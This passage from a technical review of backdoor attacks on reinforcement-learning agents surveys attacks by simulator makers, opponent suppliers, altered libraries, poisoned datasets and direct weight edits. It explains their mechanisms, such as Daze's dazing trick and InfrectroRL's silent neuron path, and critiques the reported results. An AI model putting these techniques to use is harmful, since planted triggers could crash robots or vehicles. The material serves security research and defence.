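UNIDOOR comes with no theorem. With several backdoors in one agent, the average ASR fell to 0.677, and in one multi-agent task it was only 0.049. The attack also seems to need more poisoned data than the others. In the experiments that varied the amount, the attacker altered between one transition in 64 and one in 16, or roughly 1.6% to 6.3%. Ma and colleagues did not include SleeperNets in their comparison, and the Q-Incept experiments did not include UNIDOOR, so the success rates in the different papers cannot be used to rank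 the three attacks. UNIDOOR's search also does not keep $r$ within the task's natural range, so a provider that clips rewards would presumably limit the attack, as happened with SleeperNets.

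## Who can tamper with an agent while it is being trained?

Someone other than the provider may own the computers used for training, write the simulator, supply the opponents the agent practises against, maintain the software libraries or record the data. Ma and colleagues define the scratch-training scenario by when the attack happens, so any of these parties could be the attacker. But they differ greatly in what they can see and change, and most of them could not carry out the attacks in the previous section.

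### A hired trainer or an intruder

An outsourced trainer, such as a cloud service that runs the whole job, has the most control. BACKDOORL, a 2021 attack on agents in competitive games, assumes an attacker in this position. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker builds the policy directly by imitation learning. The attacker puts together a set of recorded games, some of which show the desired response to the trigger, and trains the network to copy them, without needing false rewards. The client can only test the agent it receives.

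In SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues assume an attacker with less control. He has broken into the server or desktop where the agent trains and can read all the recorded experience, but he changes only states and rewards. BadRL requires more access. Its attacker first trains a value network on the victim's task, so he needs full access to that task, which he is unlikely to have if the provider trains in a private environment.

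In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker can change even less. The victim is a mobile robot that steers using a camera and other sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The attacker can add a trigger to the camera images in a small share of the training data but cannot alter the other sensors, the reward function or the network's architecture.

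The main objection to the early attacks is that few attackers have the access they assume. Liu and colleagues argue that this much control "would obviate the need to attack". Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that an intruder would have to break into a secured pipeline, work out how private code functions, and add a script that nobody notices. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), three of whom co-wrote the SleeperNets paper, object in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that SleeperNets needs direct access to the training machine's memory.

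Liu and colleagues' version of the objection seems too strong. An intruder who controls a training server for a week does not control the car that the agent later drives, but a backdoor lets him influence the car even after the provider has locked him out of the server. If he only sabotaged the training, the provider would notice that the agent performed badly and discard it.

The practical version of the objection is stronger, because someone who can rewrite a training program's memory could often replace the finished weights with less effort. The early experiments therefore show what an intruder could achieve, but they provide little evidence of how likely such an attack is. More recent attacks avoid this objection because they don't require an intruder.

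### The maker of a simulator

Robots usually learn in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Common simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the provider's own code computes the reward. A dishonest simulator maker therefore cannot read or alter rewards, which rules out every method in the previous section. The maker can still change what the agent observes and how its actions affect the simulation.

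Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, works because acting at random is a bad strategy in nearly every task worth training an agent for. In a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state. If the agent then takes the target action, the simulator does not carry it out, but returns the same state without the trigger and lets the agent choose again. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator "dazes" it by replacing its actions with random ones for several steps. In tasks with continuous actions, the number of random steps grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target.

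Suppose four actions are available in some state and their values are 20, 12, 6 and 2, so a random choice is worth 10 on average. When the trigger is present, choosing the target action is worth about 20, because the agent gets its free choice back. Choosing any other action is worth about 10, even if the agent is dazed for only one step. The target action is still worth more if its true value is 2, because the simulator never carries it out in a stamped state. An agent can thus learn to accelerate into a crossing when it sees the trigger, without ever experiencing the crash that follows.

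Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy optimal in the rigged simulator always takes the target action in stamped states and is also optimal in the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. Like the guarantees for SleeperNets, it also assumes that stamped states never occur naturally and that the learner reaches an optimal policy.

The researchers tested Daze on three standard MuJoCo tasks and two robot tasks of their own, in which the agent receives depth-camera images. In Intersection, a wheeled robot must cross without hitting another robot. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball to a table. The figures below are averages over five simulated training runs.

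| Task | Daze: ASR | SleeperNets: ASR | TrojDRL: ASR | Daze: return | Clean agent: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 1627.8 | 1736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 2321.5 | 2085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 0.0% | 65.5% | -5.1 | -5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 99.8% | 65.5% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

The poisoning rate was 1% on the MuJoCo tasks. An agent is no longer dazed once it has learned the backdoor, so the random steps stay rare. In Hopper, they made up 0.3% of training steps.

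Daze's lead over the older attacks is less certain than the table suggests. SleeperNets and TrojDRL were designed for discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous control. They left out UNIDOOR, which handles continuous actions. In the UNIDOOR experiments, TrojDRL had an ASR of 95.2% on a Half Cheetah task, far above the 20.3% in this comparison, so the results evidently depend heavily on the adaptation and set-up. The attacks were much closer on four Atari games at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, where Daze had an ASR between 97.6% and 99.9% and the three older attacks ranged from 88.2% to 100%.

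The trigger in the MuJoCo experiments is also artificial, an extra number that the researchers appended to the state to mark triggered and dazed steps. A real robot has no sensor that would report it. These results show that an agent can learn the link without false rewards, but not that anyone could activate the backdoor later.

Rathbun and colleagues addressed this problem in the two camera tasks by transferring the trained policies to physical Turtlebot and Fetch robots. With the trigger in view, the Turtlebot accelerated into the crossing and crashed, and the Fetch turned sharply and dropped the ball. They believe this is the first time a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent has carried over from a simulator to real hardware. The hardware evidence consists of demonstrations, plus speed measurements from two Turtlebot runs, one with the trigger and one without. The success rates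 in the table come from simulation.

A provider would find this attacker hard to catch. Developers often make simulators vary the scene or disturb the agent's actions so that the agent learns to cope with real hardware, and dazed steps look similar to these changes. A provider that trains only in the rigged simulator also has no clean data for comparison. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can inspect, though they add that inspection can fail.

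### The supplier of other agents

An agent that has to drive in traffic or play against opponents needs other agents to practise with, and providers often download them. In the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack (SCAB), from *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker supplies one of these agents. The supplied agent observes the game from its own side and controls only its own moves, all of which are legal.

In Boxing, a two-player Atari game, the trigger is four consecutive steps in which the supplied agent does nothing. The attacker wants the victim to respond by also doing nothing for four steps. The supplied agent usually plays to win, but at random moments it performs the trigger and uses a separately trained network to infer the victim's moves from changes on the screen. If the victim responds as desired, the supplied agent deliberately loses points until the victim has gained a set amount, then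 plays to win again.

The victim's reward function is honest throughout. Responding to the trigger really does lead to more points, so the learning algorithm reinforces it. For this to work, the supplied agent has to lose reliably, even to a beginner. Liu and colleagues therefore train its losing policy to maximise what the least capable opponent would earn against it:

$$\pi_{\text{lose}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi^{\text{opp}}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k R^{\text{opp}}_k\Big]$$

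Here $R^{\text{opp}}_k$ is the opponent's reward at step $k$.

The abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reports that, with 3% of the data corrupted, the attack's success rate peaks at over 90% and the victim's returns fall by 80%. The detailed results from the 2025 version show where the 90% and 80% figures apply. The table covers agents trained with PPO, using either a convolutional network (CNN), which observed only the last ten frames, or a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which retains information from further back.

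| Game | Network | ASR | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger in 30% of steps | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 | 39% |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 | 74% |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 | 35% |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 | 84% |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 | 44% |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 | 92% |

Only one of the six agents has an attack success rate above 90%, and none of the six that Liu and colleagues trained with another algorithm, DQN, reaches that level. Memory makes a clear difference, presumably because the victim's extra points arrive some time after it responds to the trigger.

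The 80% fall also requires the opponent to use the trigger in 30% of its steps. When the opponent uses it in 5% of steps, the Boxing agent's return falls 9%, from 82.6 to 75.1. Scores in these games are point differences, so zero means a draw. The Boxing agent still wins on average after the 84% fall.

But even the lower success rates are well above chance. In the Surround agent with an LSTM, the four-step response occurred spontaneously only 0.7% of the time. A clean Pong agent scored slightly higher when its opponent kept performing the trigger (19.4 compared with 18.9), so the damage comes from the backdoor.

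The 3% is not directly comparable with the poisoning rates of the other attacks, because it is the probability setting that controls how often the supplied agent starts a trigger and does not include the steps in which the agent deliberately loses.

Liu and colleagues describe the victim's training statistics as indistinguishable from those of a clean run, and illustrate this with a Pong agent that has an LSTM. But their Pong agent with a CNN scored lower during training than in a clean run, averaging 15.8 points at the 3% setting compared with 19.4. At 5%, the attack success rate rose to 55.4%, but the average fell to 12.8, which an attentive provider might notice.

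The supplied agent has to track its own score and switch between ways of playing. This is slightly more than a plain neural network does, so the attacker has to package the agent with extra code. A provider that accepts only network weights and runs them in its own code would block the current attack, though Liu and colleagues expect that future work might hide these functions in the network's architecture.

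### The author of a software component

TrojanentRL, the training-time attack in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, hides in the rollout buffer, the software component that stores recent transitions until the learning algorithm uses them. Most developers take this component from a public library and never read its code. Vyas and colleagues replace it with a version that checks for a white pixel in the corner of the game screen. When the pixel is there, the buffer alters the observation and the reward before they reach the learning algorithm. The policy then learns the backdoor much as it does under TrojDRL.

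The provider installs the altered buffer, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the provider's machine. Vyas and colleagues describe this as much less access than earlier attacks need. The attacker does need less access to start the attack, but once the buffer is running, it can read and rewrite everything that passes through it, as the intruder in SleeperNets can.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor introduced by an altered component of the training software. A provider that suspects a backdoor might discard the weights, pick a new architecture and retrain from random initial weights. Vyas and colleagues write the trained model as $\mathcal{M}(\text{Arch},\theta)$, where Arch is the architecture and $\theta$ the weights, and treat the training software $C$ separately. Retraining this way replaces Arch and $\theta$ but not the altered buffer, which is part of $C$. If the provider uses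 the same library again, the buffer poisons the new transitions and the new weights acquire the same backdoor. For the same reason, continuing to train the old weights with that library doesn't remove the backdoor.

They conclude from this that TrojanentRL is completely robust against every defence based on retraining or further training. This holds as long as the provider keeps using the altered library, but a provider that installs a clean buffer and retrains from scratch removes the backdoor. They report no retraining experiment in the main text.

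The results on six Atari games are uneven:

| Game | TrojanentRL: ASR | TrojDRL: ASR | TrojanentRL: score kept without trigger | TrojanentRL: fall in score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.2% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 29.9% | 26.9% | 97.8% | 40.8% |
| Q\*bert | 31.3% | 32.9% | 89.5% | 70.9% |
| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 26.8% | 98.0% | 77.9% |
| Seaquest | 96.7% | 99.5% | 75.8% | 98.7% |
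| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 91.3% | 92.2% |

In Breakout, random play would choose the target action a quarter of the time, so an attack success rate of 29.9% is little evidence that the trigger controls the agent's actions. The score still drops by 40.8% when the trigger appears, and the attack therefore seems to disrupt the agent's play more than steer it toward the target action. The same may be true of Q\*bert and Space Invaders. In Seaquest, the agent loses about a quarter of its score even without the trigger.

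Vyas and colleagues say that TrojanentRL equals or beats TrojDRL, but its ASR is higher only in Breakout. TrojDRL itself does far worse here than in the earlier experiments on Breakout, where its ASR was close to 100%. The low figures may therefore be due to this particular set-up, and a malicious buffer that used a better reward scheme could presumably do better. (The same paper's other attack, InfrectroRL, changes the weights of a finished agent and belongs to the republished-model scenario.)

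### The supplier of a dataset

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains an agent only on recorded transitions. Anyone who publishes or maintains the dataset can read and edit every state, action and reward in it. Unlike an attacker using UNIDOOR, they cannot watch the training or adjust the attack to the agent's progress, and they may not know which algorithm the provider will use.

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attack under these limits. The attacker wants the agent to act as badly as possible whenever the trigger appears, and so has to know the worst action in each state. Low rewards in the dataset are a poor guide, because the recordings mostly come from reasonably competent agents. Lowering the rewards for good actions does little to help, because it discourages those actions without teaching the agent a bad one. The attacker therefore trains a separate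 agent on the same dataset to *minimise* its return. The attacker then picks a share of the records, adds the trigger to each state, replaces the action with the one that agent would take, and assigns a reward higher than 75% of those in the dataset.

Gong and colleagues tested the attack with nine learning algorithms on three simulated robots and a driving task. With 10% of the records altered, performance without the trigger fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared once for 20 steps, performance fell by 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on Half Cheetah, 64.7% on Walker2D and 47.4% on the driving task.

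One of the nine algorithms, behavioural cloning, copies the recorded actions and normally ignores rewards. On Hopper its performance fell by 86.4%, more than that of several algorithms that use rewards. For this algorithm at least, the bad action recorded with the trigger was enough to cause the drop, so recomputing every reward would not have protected a provider.

The poisoning rate of 10% is far higher than the fractions of a percent that are often enough for an intruder. The datasets held between 100,000 and 2 million records, so the attacker altered between 10,000 and 200,000. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, argue that people cannot inspect such data because training in their environment takes 10 to 20 million records. Even in a dataset that large, a random sample of 100 records would contain about ten altered ones at this rate, but the inspector would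 have to recognise them. On the robot tasks, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset, so each reading looks ordinary by itself.

In results from 2022, further training on clean data improved performance when the trigger was present by only 8.1% on Half Cheetah and at most 3.4% on the other tasks. TrojanTO, the 2025 attack on agents that learn offline, changes the finished policy instead of the published dataset.

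### Learners that share their policies

In *decentralised* reinforcement learning, several agents train separately and regularly combine what they have learned. In the version that Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, studied, each agent averages the action probabilities of all $N$ shared policies:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

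A malicious participant can submit a backdoored policy without seeing anyone else's training data. But a policy that contains the whole backdoor may look suspicious, so Gao and colleagues' method, Co-Trojan, divides the trigger $f$ into fragments $f_1,\dots,f_N$. Each attacker trains a policy that responds to one fragment, and an honest agent that averages the shared policies acquires the full backdoor.

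Their theorem limits how far the assembled policy can differ from one that contains the whole backdoor:

$$\Big\lVert \pi(s+f)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(s+f_i)\Big\rVert\le 2LB$$

$L$ limits how quickly the policy's output can change as the state changes, and $B$ limits the size of the states that contain the trigger. The bound is weak, although Gao and colleagues take it as proof that the attack closely approximates its target. Two sets of action probabilities can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the theorem is informative only if $LB$ is below 1. A backdoored policy has to change its output sharply when the trigger appears, which requires a large $L$. The average also includes only policies that carry a fragment, and honest participants would dilute the effect.

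Splitting a backdoor among several policies is plausible, but Gao and colleagues offer thin evidence for it. They tested the attack on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, and their plots show a clear drop in score when the trigger is present, comparable to the drop under TrojDRL. They say that each fragment is harder to detect than a whole backdoor, but they did not run a detector on either. In their introductory maze example, the honest agent takes a longer path even though there is no obstacle. No trigger is involved, so the example shows ordinary poisoning rather than a backdoor.

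### Which assumptions are still strong?

The table sets each attack against the access it needs.

| Attacker | Attack | Can see | Can change | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced trainer | BACKDOORL | Everything | Everything, including the weights | The client hands over the whole job |
| Intruder | SleeperNets | States, actions, rewards, finished episodes | States and rewards | Access to the training machine's memory goes unnoticed |
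| Simulator maker | Daze | States and the agent's actions | Observations, and which action takes effect | The provider trusts the simulator's code |
| Supplier of other agents | SCAB | Its own view of the game and its own score | Its own legal moves | The provider runs the agent with its accompanying code |
| Component author | TrojanentRL | Everything stored in the buffer | Stored observations and rewards | The provider installs the altered library and keeps it |
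| Dataset supplier | BAFFLE | The whole dataset, but not the training | States, actions and rewards in 10% of records | The provider trains on the data without finding the altered records |
| Participants in shared learning | Co-Trojan | Their own training and the shared policies | The policies they share | Several attackers coordinate, and few honest policies dilute theirs |

Researchers sometimes disagree about what an attacker needs to know or access. Vyas and colleagues list SleeperNets as requiring knowledge of how the environment moves from one state to the next, but its designers say it does not. Liu and colleagues list BAFFLE as requiring access to the victim's observations and rewards during training, although its attacker finishes before training begins. Both comparisons make the newer attack seem less demanding.

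The objection about access has been much weaker since 2025. SCAB and Daze show that an attacker can inject a backdoor without altering the reward function or any stored reward. SCAB's success rate depends heavily on the game and the network. Daze is more consistent, but its best evidence comes from simulation. TrojanentRL answers only half of the objection, because it doesn't require a break-in but still reads and rewrites the training data.

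Instead of breaking in, the attacker in these cases relies on the provider to choose his simulator, opponent or library and use it without finding the hidden part. None of the experiments measures how often that would happen, but it is plausible, because malicious packages have reached users of machine-learning software before. The attacker also needs a trigger that he or an accomplice can later present to the deployed agent. That is easy for an opponent in a game, who only has to stand still for four steps, but much harder for a simulator maker, who may never learn where the robot is used.

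## How can a backdoor be added to an agent that is already trained?

A trained agent already does its task, so an attacker only has to teach it to respond to the trigger while preserving its normal behavior. The attacker can train the agent further on data that contain the trigger or overwrite some of its weights directly. Both methods require an editable copy of the weights, which anyone who downloads the agent has in the republished-model scenario.

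The attacks on training runs described earlier can also be used on a downloaded agent. The attacker continues the agent's trial-and-error training and edits some of the new transitions. Ma and colleagues used TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR in this way. The attacker needs a working copy of the environment throughout this training, and the result is uncertain. On three simulated robots, the ASR averaged only 0.178 and the BTP 0.745.

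Two attacks presented at conferences in 2026 need little or no data. TrojanTO, by Dai and colleagues, trains the agent further on ten recorded episodes. InfrectroRL, by Vyas and colleagues, edits the weights without any data.

| What the attacker needs | Continued trial and error | TrojanTO | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy he can change | A copy he can change | A copy he can change |
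| Data | New transitions, collected during the attack | Ten recorded episodes | None |
| Environment | Throughout the further training | Only to record the episodes | Not for the edit itself |
| Computing | A further training run | A further training run on a consumer graphics card | Minutes on a graphics processor |

An attacker using InfrectroRL would still want the environment, to check that the edited agent plays as well as before.

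### Agents that copy recorded actions

TrojanTO attacks *trajectory optimisation models*, which learn offline from recorded episodes, also known as trajectories. A well-known example is the Decision Transformer. Its input at each step is a short history of about 20 states and actions, together with the *return-to-go* of each step, the sum of all rewards still to come:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

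If the last three rewards of an episode are 5, -2 and 100, the returns-to-go are 103, 98 and 100. In training, the model learns to reproduce the recorded actions by minimizing the average squared difference between its actions and the recorded ones. At deployment, the user sets a high return as the goal, and the model produces the kind of actions that went with high returns in the recordings.

Rewards therefore have much less influence on what such a model learns. Under an actor-critic algorithm, changing a reward from +1 to -1 teaches the agent to avoid an action it would otherwise repeat. In a trajectory optimisation model, the same change alters some of the inputs but not the action the model learns to copy. To teach the target action, an attacker only has to write it into the recording. This fits what Gong and colleagues found with behavioural cloning, which also copies recorded actions.

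Dai and colleagues varied the reward attached to the target action while injecting backdoors into three kinds of model. They tested these on Walker2D and Hopper, simulated walking and hopping robots. ASR and BTP followed much the same course whatever the reward. The target action was very easy to inject, so rewards might still matter a little for harder ones.

### A loss with two parts

For each batch of recorded segments, the TrojanTO attacker makes a second copy. He leaves one copy as it is. In the other, he adds the trigger $\delta$ to a single state and replaces the action to be learned there with the target action $a^\dagger$. One part of the loss measures obedience on the altered copy $B_p$:

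$$\mathcal L_p=\mathbb E\big[(\tilde\pi(B_p)_t-a^\dagger)^2\big]$$

The other part measures the disguise on the clean copy $B_c$, where $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$:

$$\mathcal L_c=\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t}(\tilde\pi(B_c)_t-a_t)^2\Big]$$

The further training minimises $\mathcal L_p+\lambda\mathcal L_c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the disguise.

When Dai and colleagues used a single average loss over all steps, the ASR was 0.474, compared with 0.667 for the two-part loss. BTP was similar, at 0.938 for the single average and 0.916 for the two-part loss. A plausible reason for the lower ASR is that one altered step among 20 contributes only a twentieth of the average, so a model can fail to respond to the trigger and still have a low total error. A separate term for responding to the trigger gives the altered step full weight however long the segment is.

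The attack also works better when the attacker alters only one state per segment, because after deployment the trigger will appear in the middle of an ordinary history. If the attacker stamps every state during training, the model learns to respond to a history full of triggers, which it may not encounter after deployment. Stamping every state lowered the average ASR from 0.719 to 0.528 and BTP from 0.914 to 0.836.

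The disguise term compares the agent with the recordings, not with the agent before the attack, so recordings of poor play will make it play worse. TrojanTO keeps only long episodes, on the assumption that a robot that stays upright longer is doing better. In Hopper, the harmonic mean of ASR and BTP was 0.670 with long episodes, 0.344 with randomly chosen ones and 0.130 with the shortest. In Half Cheetah, the three figures were nearly equal, presumably because episodes last equally long however well the robot runs.

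TrojanTO also adjusts the trigger to the network. The attacker chooses three sensor readings to falsify, then alternates between changing their values to suit the current weights and changing the weights to suit the current values. When Dai and colleagues used a single round of each instead of alternating repeatedly, the ASR fell to 0.507.

A trigger optimised for the network may be easier to notice. BAFFLE set three of the Walker2D robot's sensor readings to 2.022, -0.210 and -0.374. The optimised values for the same readings were -3.75, -9.80 and -9.80, which a plausibility check on the sensors might flag. Optimising also does not always raise the attack success rate (ASR). In Walker2D, a hand-designed trigger using these readings had an ASR of 0.617, compared with 0.367 for the optimised one. In Half Cheetah, the hand-designed trigger had an ASR of 0.000 and the optimised one had 0.557.

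Whether the attack works can depend on which sensor readings the attacker chooses. In Half Cheetah, one set of three readings gave an attack success rate of 0.915 and another gave 0.000. Dai and colleagues tried to predict which sets would work from the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each reading influences the output, but the most influential readings did no better than randomly chosen ones. Defenders have no better method for predicting which sensors an attacker would pick.

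### What a budget of 0.3% means

The 0.3% is the attacker's ten episodes divided by 3,318, the average number of episodes in the six datasets used in the experiments. The share is 0.1% for AntMaze, a navigation task with 10,153 episodes, and 1.7% for Kitchen, a task with 600 episodes in which a robot arm handles kitchen objects.

The 0.3% measures how little data the attacker has to collect. It is not comparable with the poisoning rates of attacks on training runs, because only the attacker trains on the ten episodes. He goes over them many times, and every clean batch has a counterpart that contains the trigger. The figure also doesn't show how easily someone could spot the altered records, because he never publishes them.

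The attacker can collect the episodes by running the downloaded agent a few times, much as many users do to check a model after loading it. Dai and colleagues simulated this step by sampling episodes from the original dataset, so they didn't show that an attacker's own recordings work equally well. That seems likely, though, because recordings of the agent itself most closely match the behaviour he wants to preserve.

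Extra data mainly help the backdoored agent perform normally when the trigger is absent. In Hopper, increasing the data from 10 to 100 episodes raised BTP from 0.87 to 0.99 but ASR only from 0.65 to 0.67.

### Some target actions are much harder to inject

Across six tasks, three kinds of model and three target actions, TrojanTO averaged an ASR of 0.719 and a BTP of 0.914. BAFFLE, with 10% of the episodes altered, averaged 0.369 and 0.792. (For three tasks, the detailed results have BAFFLE's two measures the other way round from another table in the same paper. If the other table is right, BAFFLE's averages are about 0.33 and 0.83.)

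The results behind the TrojanTO average vary widely with the target action. The clearest demonstration is a preliminary experiment on Walker2D, in which Dai and colleagues used BAFFLE instead of their own attack. An action in Walker2D is six numbers between -1 and 1, one for each joint. The ASR was 0.993 when the target was 1 for every joint, 0.110 when it was 0 for every joint, and 0.243 when it was a fixed set of random values.

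The likely reason is that a joint's output cannot exceed 1, so when the target is 1, training can push the output upwards without overshooting. When the target is 0, the output can miss in either direction, and all six outputs have to fall within the tolerance at once.

The 0.993 result did not hold in another experiment in the same paper. There, BAFFLE had an ASR of 0.000 with the same task, target and share of altered episodes (10%), but apparently with the trigger on different sensor readings.

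TrojanTO reduces the gap in ASR between targets but does not close it. Its ASR averaged 0.979 when the target was 1 for every joint and 0.550 when the target values rose by 0.1 from joint to joint. For the fixed random values, the ASR calculated from the overall average is about 0.63. The table shows the ASR for the plain Decision Transformer and the Graph Decision Transformer, a variant that represents the input sequence as a causal graph.

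| Task | Model | All joints at 1 | Rising values | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | Decision Transformer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Half Cheetah | Graph Decision Transformer | 1.000 | 0.907 | 0.993 |
| Walker2D | Decision Transformer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Walker2D | Graph Decision Transformer | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.110 |
| Hopper | Decision Transformer | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.067 |
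| Hopper | Graph Decision Transformer | 1.000 | 0.130 | 0.395 |

The difficulty depends on more than the target action. In Walker2D, the same two target actions worked almost perfectly on the plain model but mostly failed on its variant. In Hopper, the plain model almost never produced either target, even though Hopper has only three joints.

One failure may be an artefact of the test. On the simulated hand that turns a pen, none of the attacks produced the rising values that make up the target action. The hand takes 24 numbers, and values that rise from 0 in steps of 0.1 exceed its limit of 1 from the twelfth onward. Unless they were rescaled, the hand could not have performed the target action.

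The attack is also not always well hidden. A Decision Transformer in the Kitchen task had a BTP of only 0.455 after the attack, which a user would probably notice, although Dai and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary performance as negligible.

Earlier studies commonly used extreme target actions, so their success rates probably overstate how precisely an attacker can control a robot. Simple sabotage rarely requires precise control, since full torque at every joint is enough to topple a walking robot.

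### Editing the weights directly

Dai and colleagues list as a limitation that TrojanTO needs further training. They suggest that attackers could adapt editing methods that have put backdoors into language models within seconds. InfrectroRL already edits policy networks directly, using an idea first developed for other kinds of network.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through an activation function. The common ReLU function outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. A neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer. InfrectroRL uses this property to build a path of neurons, one in each layer, that output zero on ordinary screens.

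The attacker picks a neuron in the first layer and sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger area, so that nothing else on the screen affects it. He then fits the trigger to the neuron. A trigger pixel becomes white (1) if its weight is positive and black (0) if its weight is negative, which makes the neuron's sum as large as it can be. Finally, he sets the bias so that the sum is a small positive number $\kappa$ when the exact trigger is on the screen. For any screen $s$, the output of the neuron is then

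$$q(s)=\max\Big(0,\ \kappa-\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{trigger}}\big|w_n(s_n-\Delta_n)\big|\Big)$$

where $w_n$ is the weight for pixel $n$ and $\Delta_n$ is the trigger's value at that pixel. Every deviation from the trigger subtracts something from $\kappa$. As a toy example, take four white trigger pixels, weights of 10 and $\kappa=1$. If all four pixels are a very light grey, at 0.9 instead of 1, the deviations subtract $4\times10\times0.1=4$, and the output is zero. The neuron responds only when the area matches the trigger almost exactly.

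In each later layer, one neuron multiplies the signal from the previous neuron on the path by a constant and passes it on. With a constant of 10, a signal of 1 grows to 1,000 after three more layers. In the output layer, this signal raises the score of the target action and lowers the scores of all the others. The signal is much larger than the ordinary scores, so the agent takes the target action almost regardless of what else is on the screen.

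These steps require no recordings of the game, only the weights, the range of pixel values and the position of the target action in the network's output. The attacker has somewhat less control over the trigger than one who trains the agent, because the signs of the chosen neuron's weights determine which pixels are white and which are black.

### How much ordinary performance can the edit cost?

While the path is silent, the edited agent behaves like a copy of the original from which someone has removed those neurons. Vyas and colleagues state this as a lemma: on clean input, the backdoored policy has the same expected return as this "pruned" one. The disguise then depends on how much the agent misses the neurons it lost. Their theorem sets a limit on the difference:

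$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_p)|\le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

$J$ is the expected return, $\pi$ the original policy, $\pi_p$ the pruned policy, $r_{\max}$ the highest possible reward, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $d$ limits how much the next-state probabilities can differ between the two policies. $B$ is the total strength of the removed connections, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the randomness in the agent's actions. $B$ is small if the removed connections were weak, and a larger $\sigma$ makes a given change matter less.

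The bound is loose at common discount factors. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 100, but the term with $d$ exceeds 100 once $d$ is above about 0.005. The theorem is therefore informative only if the two policies lead to almost identical next states, which is close to assuming that the edit does no harm.

The theorem also doesn't cover the agents in the experiments. It assumes a fully connected network with one hidden layer that draws continuous actions from a normal distribution. Agents that play Atari games normally use convolutional layers and choose from a fixed set of actions. Vyas and colleagues argue that more layers would be easy to add, but they leave convolutional networks to future research. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole screen, so the description of a neuron tied to one area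 of the screen doesn't directly apply either.

The argument has another gap. The lemma limits the damage from removing a path of neurons, but the proof of the theorem removes the influence of one input on all hidden neurons. The limit does not automatically apply to this second change, so the case for the disguise rests on the measured scores.

### Results on six Atari games

Vyas and colleagues edited agents trained with PPO and tested them over 150 episodes. Besides the ASR, they report two measures based on the score. *Clean data accuracy* (CDA) is the backdoored agent's score without the trigger, as a percentage of a clean agent's score. It serves the same purpose as BTP but omits the random baseline. The *attack effectiveness rate* (AER) is the average percentage drop in score when the trigger appears. The table includes BadRL for comparison.

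| Game | InfrectroRL: ASR | InfrectroRL: CDA | InfrectroRL: AER | BadRL: ASR | BadRL: CDA | BadRL: AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.70% | 100% |
| Breakout | 99.86% | 100% | 98.67% | 89.92% | 95.44% | 95.43% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 85.21% | 100% | 49.76% | 75.56% | 74.36% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 100% | 73.41% | 99.84% | 78.72% | 95.68% |
| Seaquest | 100% | 87.25% | 97.64% | 100% | 92.25% | 95.23% |
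| Beam Rider | 100% | 94.36% | 75.63% | 100% | 95.21% | 80.35% |

The agents took the target action almost every time the trigger appeared. Unlike the robots in the TrojanTO experiments, they only had to choose one action from a fixed list. The damage was similar in further tests with other target actions.

A backdoor can make an agent take the target action every time and still do less damage than another backdoor. In Space Invaders, the InfrectroRL agent took the target action every time and kept about a quarter of its score, while BadRL's agent kept less than 5%.

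The backdoor is well hidden in four of the six games but less so in Q\*bert and Seaquest, where the agent lost 13% to 15% of its ordinary score. Vyas and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores, so part of the loss may be chance. They describe InfrectroRL as better hidden than the older attacks in almost all games, but agents attacked with BadRL kept more of their ordinary score in two of the six. They also report that two defences that removed TrojDRL's backdoor failed to remove InfrectroRL's.

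### Why did TrojDRL do so badly in the same test?

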